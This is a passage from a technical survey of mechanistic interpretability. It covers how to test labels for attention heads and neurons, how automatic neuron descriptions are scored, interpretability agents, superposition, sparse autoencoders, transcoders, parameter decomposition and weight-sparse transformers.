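The describer also isn't given what the neuron writes. The texts that activate a year-suppressing neuron would contain many years, so the describer could reasonably output "predicts years", the reverse of the neuron's direct effect. Giving it the tokens that the output vector raises and lowers would correct this mistake. These tokens wouldn't help with neuron 11.2378, whose effect on confidence appears only when a researcher changes its activation and recomputes the final normalisation.

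Most systems also write one description per neuron, which doesn't suit polysemantic neurons. The describer may mention only the neuron's most common meaning or use a phrase broad enough to cover all its meanings. Bills and colleagues noticed that their descriptions were often too broad. Feldhus and Kopf add that the wording depends heavily on the prompt and on which model writes the description, so two systems can describe the same neuron differently from identical activations.

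## Testing whether a role label holds

A label such as "previous-token head" or "legal clauses" summarizes the examples its author looked at. To test whether it holds more widely, a researcher has to work out what it implies about other examples and decide in advance which results would count against it.

### Turning a label into predictions

A label should imply when the component acts, when it doesn't, what it writes, and what altering it would change. For a previous-token head, the predictions might be:

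| Question | Prediction | Result that would count against the label |
|---|---|---|
| When does it act? | On ordinary text, it attends most to the previous token | It does so on only some kinds of text |
| When does it not act? | It doesn't look further back for a relevant word | It attends to the earlier mention when a name repeats |
| What does it write? | A vector that identifies the previous token | Much the same vector whatever the previous token is |
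| What does altering it change? | Later induction heads lose their matches | They still find them, even without the other previous-token heads |

Head 2.6 of Pythia-160M often fails the first prediction. An earlier study of the Mary and John task had labelled it a previous-token head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked it on 150 texts from a large mixed collection, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A head with no preference among many tokens would favor the previous token far less often, so the label has some basis. It may also be accurate for the Mary and John prompts, but it does not fit most of the cases in the broader test.

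A label for a group of heads can hide similar variation among its members. Haklay and colleagues tested 40 heads in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that earlier researchers called "value fetchers". The prompts list which object is in which box, then ask what one box contains, and these heads supposedly retrieve the right object. Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the right object on more than half of the 500 prompts. Head 15.5 attended most to the right object on 90% of prompts, and its output almost never favoured a wrong object from the list. Head 24.5 did so on only 17%, and its output favoured a wrong object on 66%.

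### Held-out text, random components and other tasks

The text that suggested a label can't also confirm it, partly because a head can score highest by chance. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any real effect on a task, and we measured each with some independent random error, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. Testing the chosen head on new prompts removes this selection bias. The prompts should also vary in wording and subject, because new sentences from the old template can't show whether the label holds outside it.

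Comparing the selected components with random ones shows how much of a result depends on the selection. The random components should match the selected ones in number and, where possible, in layer. Quirke made this comparison for the heads he selected in Qwen, Llama and Mistral. In every case he checked, removing the selected heads did unusually large damage compared with removing random sets. But the type of task could be read from the outputs of random heads in the same layers at least as well as from those of the selected heads. Being able to read the task from a head's output was therefore no evidence that the head had a special role in it.

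Testing a component on tasks outside its label shows whether the label is too narrow. Removing head 23.12 of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers by 0.258, which was 0.170 more than for any other type of question. This suggests that the head specializes in arithmetic. But when Quirke checked the model's actual answers, he found that removing the head spoiled 9.2% of the arithmetic answers and up to 10.0% of the answers in another category, mostly questions about clock times. He instead describes the head as supporting the expected answer while the model is producing it.

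### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke separates four findings that researchers often combine into a single claim about a head's role. His clearest case concerns Qwen's answers to questions such as "What time is it three hours after five o'clock?" He measured damage in nats, which are natural-log units, so a loss of 1.875 nats in log-probability divides the probability by $e^{1.875}$, or about 6.5.

| Evidence | Question | Result for clock times |
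|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Does removing the heads damage this task more than others? | 1.875 nats of damage, against at most 0.486 elsewhere |
| Decodability | Can a simple classifier read the type of task from the heads' outputs? | Yes; accuracy was 77–91% across Qwen's selected sets |
| Same-prompt repair | After removal, does restoring the original output undo the damage? | Restoring the leading head on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% |
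| Cross-prompt transfer | Does the output carry the operation into another prompt? | No; the answer shifted by 1.209 nats, against 1.338 for a control |

The necessity figure covers five heads together, while the repair and transfer figures cover only the leading head. Transferring the outputs of all five heads gave the same pattern, with 1.328 nats against 1.600 for the control.

The transfer test took the head's output from a prompt that required addition and inserted it into a matching prompt that required subtraction. If the output carried "add", the addition prompt's answer should have become more likely. It did, by 1.209 nats, which makes that answer about 3.4 times as likely. But the shift was larger in a control where both prompts required the same operation and differed only in other ways. Answers that only had the right format also became more likely. The head's output evidently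 carried general information about its source prompt. Without the control, the result would have looked like a successful transfer of addition.

Eight of the heads or groups of heads in Quirke's main comparison passed the first three tests, and restoring their output on the prompt repaired most of the damage, but all eight failed the fourth test. For one Llama head, restoring the output repaired essentially all the damage, but transferring it to the other prompt changed that prompt's answer by just 0.001 nats.

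A negative result means little unless the method can detect a transferable state when one exists. Quirke ran two positive controls. In the first, he added a function vector to Qwen on prompts that didn't specify which comparison to make, and Qwen's success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison. In the second, he trained three small two-layer models, from different random starting points, to add and subtract. One of them formed a compact state representing the operation. When he inserted a state that conflicted with the operation in the prompt, the model gave the inserted operation's answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The other two models formed no such state, so they couldn't be used to test the method.

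Neither control closely matches the main experiment. The function vector didn't have to overcome an instruction, and the small model's state was a direction in the residual stream, not the output of a head. Quirke therefore says his results don't prove that Qwen, Llama and Mistral lack portable states.

The coverage is also incomplete. He ran the full set of transfer controls on about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task type, with only 25 prompts for each task type. The original transfer results for heads also lack a complete set of uncertainty intervals. The evidence includes enough good counterexamples to show that the first three findings don't imply the fourth, but we can't estimate from it how often heads pass all four tests.

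In a later experiment on Qwen, Quirke studied directions in the residual stream instead of heads and found one that distinguished addition from subtraction inside expressions such as $(a+b)\times c$. Adding it during generation produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way, which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. One of the two changes hardly affected the model, so that result is weaker evidence.

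### When transfer is a fair demand

Some roles should fail a transfer test. A head may track details of the current prompt that later components need but that would be useless or misleading in another prompt. Its output could perfectly restore the original computation without containing any instruction that applies to other prompts.

Changing one head may fail to change the answer even if that head carries information about the operation, because the new prompt also specifies the operation. If the prompt asks for a time "before" five o'clock, every other head can still attend to "before", and the rest of the model may outweigh the changed head. The function vector that worked on an unspecified task but failed against an explicit instruction suggests that this can happen.

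But an output that depends on context can still transfer between some prompts. The S-inhibition heads in the Mary and John circuit write a pointer to an earlier position, which makes sense only for a particular arrangement of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues inserted a reversed pointer into prompts with a compatible arrangement, the model favoured the wrong name on average. The pointer transferred because it meant the same thing in both prompts. We would expect it to fail if the distance between the names changed.

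The test should therefore depend on the label. If the label is that a head stores "addition", its output should favour addition in another prompt, at least when that prompt leaves the operation open. If the label is only that the head keeps track of the details of a clock question, changing those details should change its output in the predicted way. Quirke's results are a good reason to reject the first label for the Qwen head, but they don't rule out the second.

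### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Language models have written descriptions of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers need automatic scores to tell which descriptions to trust. The most common score, from Bills and colleagues' work on GPT-2 XL, uses a second language model as a simulator. Given a description and a piece of text, the simulator predicts how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations (see also *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024).

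Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions score at least 0.8, although another count gives 1,700. They note that a score depends on the simulator as well as the description, so a capable simulator may make up for a vague description.

Detection is a simpler task in which the judging model receives a whole text and predicts only whether it would activate the neuron. The model doesn't have to predict exact activation strengths, but a description can pass without identifying which word in the text matters. Researchers can also test a description without a simulator by collecting texts that fit it and texts that don't, then measuring how well the neuron's real activations separate the two groups.

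These scores measure how well a description matches what activates a neuron. To test the neuron's effect on the output, an experimenter raises its activation and checks whether the output changes as the description implies. For example, raising the activation of a neuron described as "promotes years" should make years more likely. This test would show that the description is wrong for the year-suppressing neurons in GPT-2, even though simulation and detection might both score it highly. Feldhus and Kopf consider output tests the most rigorous kind, but note that most automatic scores are still correlational.

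Scores can also help improve descriptions. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) reports that descriptions scored higher after GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised the descriptions based on how the neurons responded to them. More capable models also wrote better-scoring descriptions, though GPT-4's still scored lower than people's. The final score should come from text that wasn't used to revise the description.

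### Errors that a good correlation hides

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited some of the best descriptions from the GPT-2 XL project. They took 300 neurons at random from those whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron was active, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the words there fit. They then calculated

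$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{fits and active}}{\text{fits}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{fits and active}}{\text{active}} .$$

Average precision was 0.64, meaning that neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the examples that should have activated them. Average recall was 0.50, so about half of their activity fell on words that their descriptions didn't cover. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

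Among these 300 descriptions, the original score was no help in finding the better ones. Its correlation with their F1 scores was −0.1. The way Bills and colleagues calculated it explains why. They used ten pieces of text for each neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description says "2000 and 2001". The top five texts all contain "2000", so the description looks right. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is

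$$1-(1-0.001)^5\approx0.5\%.$$

The description would almost certainly get a perfect score, although half of what it says is wrong.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active. This test is stricter than the original claim, which covered only a neuron's strongest activations, so recall may be low partly because of weak responses that the description was never meant to cover. The stricter threshold doesn't explain the low precision, because a neuron that stays at or below zero on "Thursday" isn't responding to it even weakly.

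They also trained a simple classifier to predict from several neurons at once whether a word fits a description. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons that had similar descriptions, but it was 0.69 with 16 random neurons, so the higher score isn't good evidence for the descriptions.

Huang and colleagues tested for causal effects using tasks that the model always gets right. If a neuron represents years, then replacing its activation on "The year after 2023 is" with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They found little or no evidence of such effects, which counts against the claim that these neurons control the concepts in their descriptions. The neurons could still play a smaller role, because a model that spreads a year over many neurons would give the same answer when only one of them changes.

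### Labels from research agents

Language models can now run the experiments as well as describe the results. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, that studies one component at a time. It examines attention patterns and the tokens the component promotes, patches activations, writes new prompts and revises its hypotheses. A comparison system received a fixed set of results and wrote its description in a single pass.

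Both systems were tested on six published circuits, each with 8 to 64 components. Two were for the Mary and John task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four completed a later year, formed an acronym, recalled an object's colour, and tracked which object was in which box. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the roles in the circuit's original paper.

The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component but did about as well overall as the one-shot system. Both came fairly close to the published accounts but did not match them consistently. Choosing from a list of roles is also a lenient test. The year circuit has only two roles, one held entirely by heads and the other entirely by feed-forward sublayers, so a description could match just by fitting the type of component.

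Claude's memory may also have helped. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any results, it listed the classes of heads and most of the heads in them. During the experiments it never mentioned recognising the task, and it usually didn't use the paper's terms. It didn't recall the box-tracking circuit, but could still guess a similar mechanism from one example prompt.

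To find out how much the systems relied on the evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results for the Mary and John task with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share passed 70%, then fell sharply, so memory alone doesn't explain the performance. The steady accuracy below 70% is harder to interpret, because a strong pattern can remain visible in a half-shuffled result.

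Agreement with a published label also doesn't prove that a new label is right. In one run, after even trying prompts about companies, the agent concluded that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small picks out the human recipient of an action and is specialised for human names. This fits the head's known name-mover role. But the acronym study, another of the six, found that the same head copies capital letters, which contradicts "specialised for human names". It would have been fine for the agent to describe only the head's role on the Mary and John prompts.

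### Testing whether heads are interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same role, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the query and key weights of two heads, measure how far the next-token probabilities move, and do the same for the value and output weights. The average of the two changes is the distance between the heads:

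$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\big(d_{QK}+d_{OV}\big).$$

Each $d$ is a Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A head's silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance from its own group and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other group. If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the averages for five circuits.

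| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups always scored higher than random ones, so the distance captures some information about the heads' roles. Groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the published ones, except in Pythia-160M, where score and agreement were almost unrelated. But even the published groups scored low on a scale that runs up to 1. Either their members differ a good deal or the test is a poor measure of shared function.

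Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept, and it can mislead in several ways. Two heads with little influence will seem interchangeable whatever they do, since swapping them changes almost nothing. Self-repair can hide a harmful swap. Two heads in different blocks may do the same job but need their input in different forms, so swapping their weights breaks both. The score also measures only the grouping, so a coherent group could still have the wrong label.

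### What to report beside a label

1. **Scope.** Name the model, the kind of text and the token positions that the label covers. "Copies names on the Mary and John prompts" and "copies names" need different evidence.
2. **Source of the label.** Say which examples suggested it, and whether the person or model that wrote it could already have known the published answer.
3. **Held-out results.** Give the number and type of new texts, how often the component acted when the label said it should, and how often it acted when the label said it shouldn't. For a neuron, cover the whole range of activations.
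4. **Output.** Describe what the component writes and which later components use it, if anyone has checked.
5. **Effect of altering it.** State the replacement, the metric, the average effect and its spread across prompts.
6. **Comparisons.** Give the same figures for random components of matched number and layer, and for tasks outside the claim.
7. **Kinds of evidence.** List necessity, decodability, same-prompt repair and cross-prompt transfer separately, marking each as passed, failed, untested or irrelevant to the claim. For a failed transfer, say whether the method worked on a known transferable state.
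8. **Exceptions.** Include the inputs where the label fails and any other roles that the component has on different tasks.

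## Whether heads and neurons are the right units

Some labels fail because they are badly worded, and others because the head or neuron does too many things for any short label to describe. If the second problem is common, the model's computation may be organised in units that are spread across multiple heads and neurons. In that case, even an exact split of the block's update into heads and neurons would divide it into the wrong parts.

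### Superposition

Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the text that a model represents, such as being about law. A model can probably use far more features than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. For example, two gated neurons could represent three features:

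| Text about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sport | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. If the neurons' output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the three directions keep this arrangement in the stream. A later component can then test for a feature by taking the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. On a text about law, the dot product is 1 for law and −0.5 for both music and sport, which become zero, so two neurons have carried three features without error.

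The scheme fails when features occur together. On a text about music and law, the activations add up to $(0.5, 0.87)$, and the readings for both features fall from 1 to 0.5. If all three features are present, the activations cancel and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

On the law text, the sublayer writes $-0.5\,w_1^{\text{out}}+0.87\,w_2^{\text{out}}$. This split into neurons is exact, but neither term means "law". Neuron 1 writes the same vector for law and sport, and only the combination with neuron 2 distinguishes them. A researcher who read neuron 1's strongest positive examples would call it a music neuron. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the idea that an ordinary model approximates a much larger network with fewer, untangled connections. Superposition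 remains a hypothesis about why neurons are hard to interpret.

### Features spread over several heads

A function can similarly be spread across several heads. Suppose six heads each give 0.2 of their attention to the previous token, and all write the same vector $w$ per unit of attention. Together they write $1.2w$, while a single head attending only to the previous token would write $w$. None of the six would pass a test for previous-token heads, and ablating any one would remove only a sixth of the signal. A simple trained example is Adhikari's one-layer model, in which only the sum of the two heads' outputs singles out the right name.

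Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for such sharing in a four-layer model with six heads per block. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and elsewhere. They split the query and key matrices of a whole attention sublayer into simple parts, each of which reads one direction of the stream. If $V_c$ is the direction that query part $c$ reads and $U_c^h$ is what it adds to the queries of head $h$, and likewise for key part $c'$, then without the rotary embeddings

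$$W_Q^{h\top}W_K^h=\sum_{c,c'}V_c\,\big(U_c^h\cdot U_{c'}^h\big)\,V_{c'}^{\top}.$$

The directions $V_c$ and $V_{c'}$ are the same for every head, and only the number in brackets differs, so one pair of a query part and a key part can raise attention scores in several heads. In the second block, for instance, one query part is active on forms of "to be", and one key part is active on words that predict them, such as "there".

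Most query and key parts had nonzero weights in all six heads. Braun and colleagues treat this as weak evidence, because a nonzero weight may make no difference to what a head does. They then studied three behaviours, including attention to the previous token, and report that each is spread across heads.

### What could replace heads and neurons

A sparse autoencoder replaces a vector of activations $h$ with a sum of a few learned directions. Barez and colleagues write this as

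$$h\approx Dz,\qquad z=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h+b_{\text{in}}),$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $\sigma$ is an activation function, and most entries of $z$ are zero. $D$ has more columns than $h$ has coordinates. In the toy example, the ideal $D$ would have three columns, and a text about law would need one nonzero coefficient instead of two.

The sum never matches $h$ exactly, and the error can be large. Braun and colleagues cite an experiment in which an autoencoder with 16 million directions replaced the activations of one GPT-4 layer. The model then predicted text only as well as it would have after 10% of its training computation. Researchers also have to train an autoencoder for each place in the model they want to study and keep it in memory. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the results are unstable from one training run to the next. *SAEBench*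 (2025) found that larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better but can be worse at isolating a concept.

A transcoder replaces the feed-forward computation with a wide layer of units, few of which are active at once, that learns to predict the sublayer's output from its input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with autoencoders on a model whose feed-forward output is, by design, a sum of known vectors. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than the autoencoder's, and its output vectors had a 52.6% higher average cosine similarity to the true ones. This favours transcoders for studying what a sublayer computes, though ordinary models have no known vectors to check against. Transcoders have the same kinds of drawback as autoencoders, and they do not address attention.

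Parameter decomposition divides up the weights. Braun and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices plus a small remainder:

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}+\Delta .$$

A rank-one part reads a single direction and writes a single direction. A second network estimates how important each part is for every token, from 0 to 1. Training lowers these estimates while requiring that removing unimportant parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, preserve the model's predictions. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method tries random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones.

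The resulting decomposition of a 67-million-parameter model has about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 matter at each token. With all the parts switched on and the remainder left out, the prediction error is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raises the error to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The method also doesn't fully meet its own standard. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but these results leave it unclear which parts the model doesn't need.

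Parameter decomposition avoids one problem with learned dictionaries, which tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones as they grow. With eight times as much capacity, it used about the same number of parts. It also lost less accuracy than transcoders with the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and evaluated the methods on a matched range of objectives. The model in this experiment is less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

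### Small circuits made of neurons

Part of the case against neurons came from comparisons that used the wrong activations. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with learned features used the coordinates of the feed-forward sublayer's output, which are axes of the residual stream rather than neurons. They instead used the neurons' activations, taken just before the output projection.

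Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the matched prompt "The parent" reverses the answer. Three harder templates put other words between subject and verb or test the verb inside a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each template, the researchers scored every unit on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit $C$, and tested it on 40 new pairs. Everything outside the circuit received its average activation. If $m$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the units averaged, then

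$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's activations replaced by their averages and the rest of the model left intact, so the ideal score is 0.

For the same quality, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With integrated gradients, they were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Switching to RelP closed that gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with 458,752. (The count treats one neuron at two token positions as two units.)

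Neurons also kept their advantage over output coordinates without matched prompts for scoring the units, and with zeros in place of averages. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than output-coordinate circuits, and neurons remained competitive with autoencoder features when the autoencoder grew from about 16,000 features to 65,000. Neuron circuits were also much smaller than output-coordinate circuits in the 9-billion-parameter version.

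The connections among a small set of neurons can still be complicated. When Arora and colleagues also selected connections among the top 1,000 units, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### From Dallas to Austin

The second experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the model has to get from the city to Texas and then to Austin. An earlier study of another model had found learned features for these steps.

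Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons with high scores for the Dallas question. They picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

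One neuron, 23.8079, had a strong effect by itself. Its description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Varying its activation between zero and twice the normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital.

The researchers chose the neurons in the Dallas diagram partly for their readable descriptions, and had already excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every dataset. The steering results therefore show that some neurons have understandable effects, but not that the other 234 do.

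### Few neurons, several meanings

Arora and colleagues tested whether a few neurons are enough to control a behaviour, not whether each neuron has one meaning. A few neurons can be enough even if each has several meanings. In the toy example, neuron 1 would be a complete circuit on a set of prompts about music alone, although it also responds to law and sport.

Their experiment on addition illustrates the difference. They ran Llama on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one for each digit. Neuron 21.10677, when negative, had a higher score on a random sum ending in 1 than on a random other sum 99.9% of the time. Searches for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 found nothing comparable, so searching many neurons doesn't by itself explain the result. But neuron 21.10677's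 automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron that tracks sums ending in 7 has a description about years, with 2017 and 1797 as examples. Either these descriptions miss what the neurons do, or the neurons have one role in arithmetic and others elsewhere.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared feed-forward neurons with 13 transcoders for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They counted the positive and negative activations of each gated neuron as separate units and kept only the strongest at each token, typically around 50.

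| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching the original model's predictions | Neurons better, after training a linear correction |
| Reconstructing the sublayer's output | Transcoders better |
| Coherence of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Coherence over the full range of activations | Transcoders better |
| Firing on a particular two-word phrase | Transcoders 75.6%, neurons near 0% |

Without the linear correction, the pruned neurons matched the model's predictions poorly, so the first result doesn't describe uncorrected neurons. The next-to-last comparison supports the case for polysemantic neurons, whose strongest activations may have one clear theme while their weaker ones have several.

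Many transcoder features were also close copies of single neurons, in both what they read and write. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these copies accounted for 57.9% of feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 82.8% in the 27-billion-parameter one. They were much rarer in early layers. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 32,000 features twice from different starting points, about 9,800 features appeared both times, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, close to the 20,480 signed neurons in the sublayer.

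A feature that doesn't reappear could still be useful. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined neurons into features specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features. Their evidence comes from dense models without chat training, and mostly from English text. In one mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, neurons fired on the right phrase in 20.1% of cases, so the answer may depend on the architecture.

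### Training models with fewer connections

Another option is to train a model whose own components are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates.

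They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many components as possible while keeping the error below a target. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error.

In the circuit for quotation marks, for example, one neuron in the first feed-forward sublayer detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, counting individual attention and residual coordinates as nodes. Some, but not all, of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training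 text.

For nested lists, the researchers found that the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. This correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for their explanation than a tidy circuit alone. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

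Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights across general text. A language model described when each weight mattered. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied. To pass, this had to preserve at least 75% of the weight's effect on prediction error, averaged over ten new samples of text, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover little. In Gao and colleagues' model, 15.0% of the nonzero weights passed reliably. A sparse model trained on simple stories scored 9.6%, against 1.5% for an ordinary model with the same architecture and training text. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these figures. Sparsity helped, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that passed the test.

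Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser worsens its predictions, but widening it without adding nonzero weights improves its predictions and makes it easier to interpret. The researchers have not yet managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

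They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change onto the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example worked less well, so this is only early evidence that sparse circuits can help explain existing models.

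### Choosing a unit

Heads are the natural starting point for studying how information moves between tokens, since each head has its own attention pattern and researchers can remove or patch it directly. If several heads in a block show the same weak pattern, or if removing them has an effect only when all of them are removed, the group is a better unit than any one head.

In feed-forward sublayers, neurons should be the first units to analyze, especially in late layers. They require no extra training, leave no reconstruction error, and are available for every saved version of a model.

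Learned features are worth using when the concept is narrower than any neuron, such as a particular phrase, or when the neurons involved each respond to several things. Such cases are likely in early layers. Before relying on a learned feature, a researcher should check whether a single neuron already matches it and whether it reappears when training starts from different weights. The researcher should also report the error term with the result. For now, parameter decomposition and sparse training make most sense when the researcher can choose a small model.
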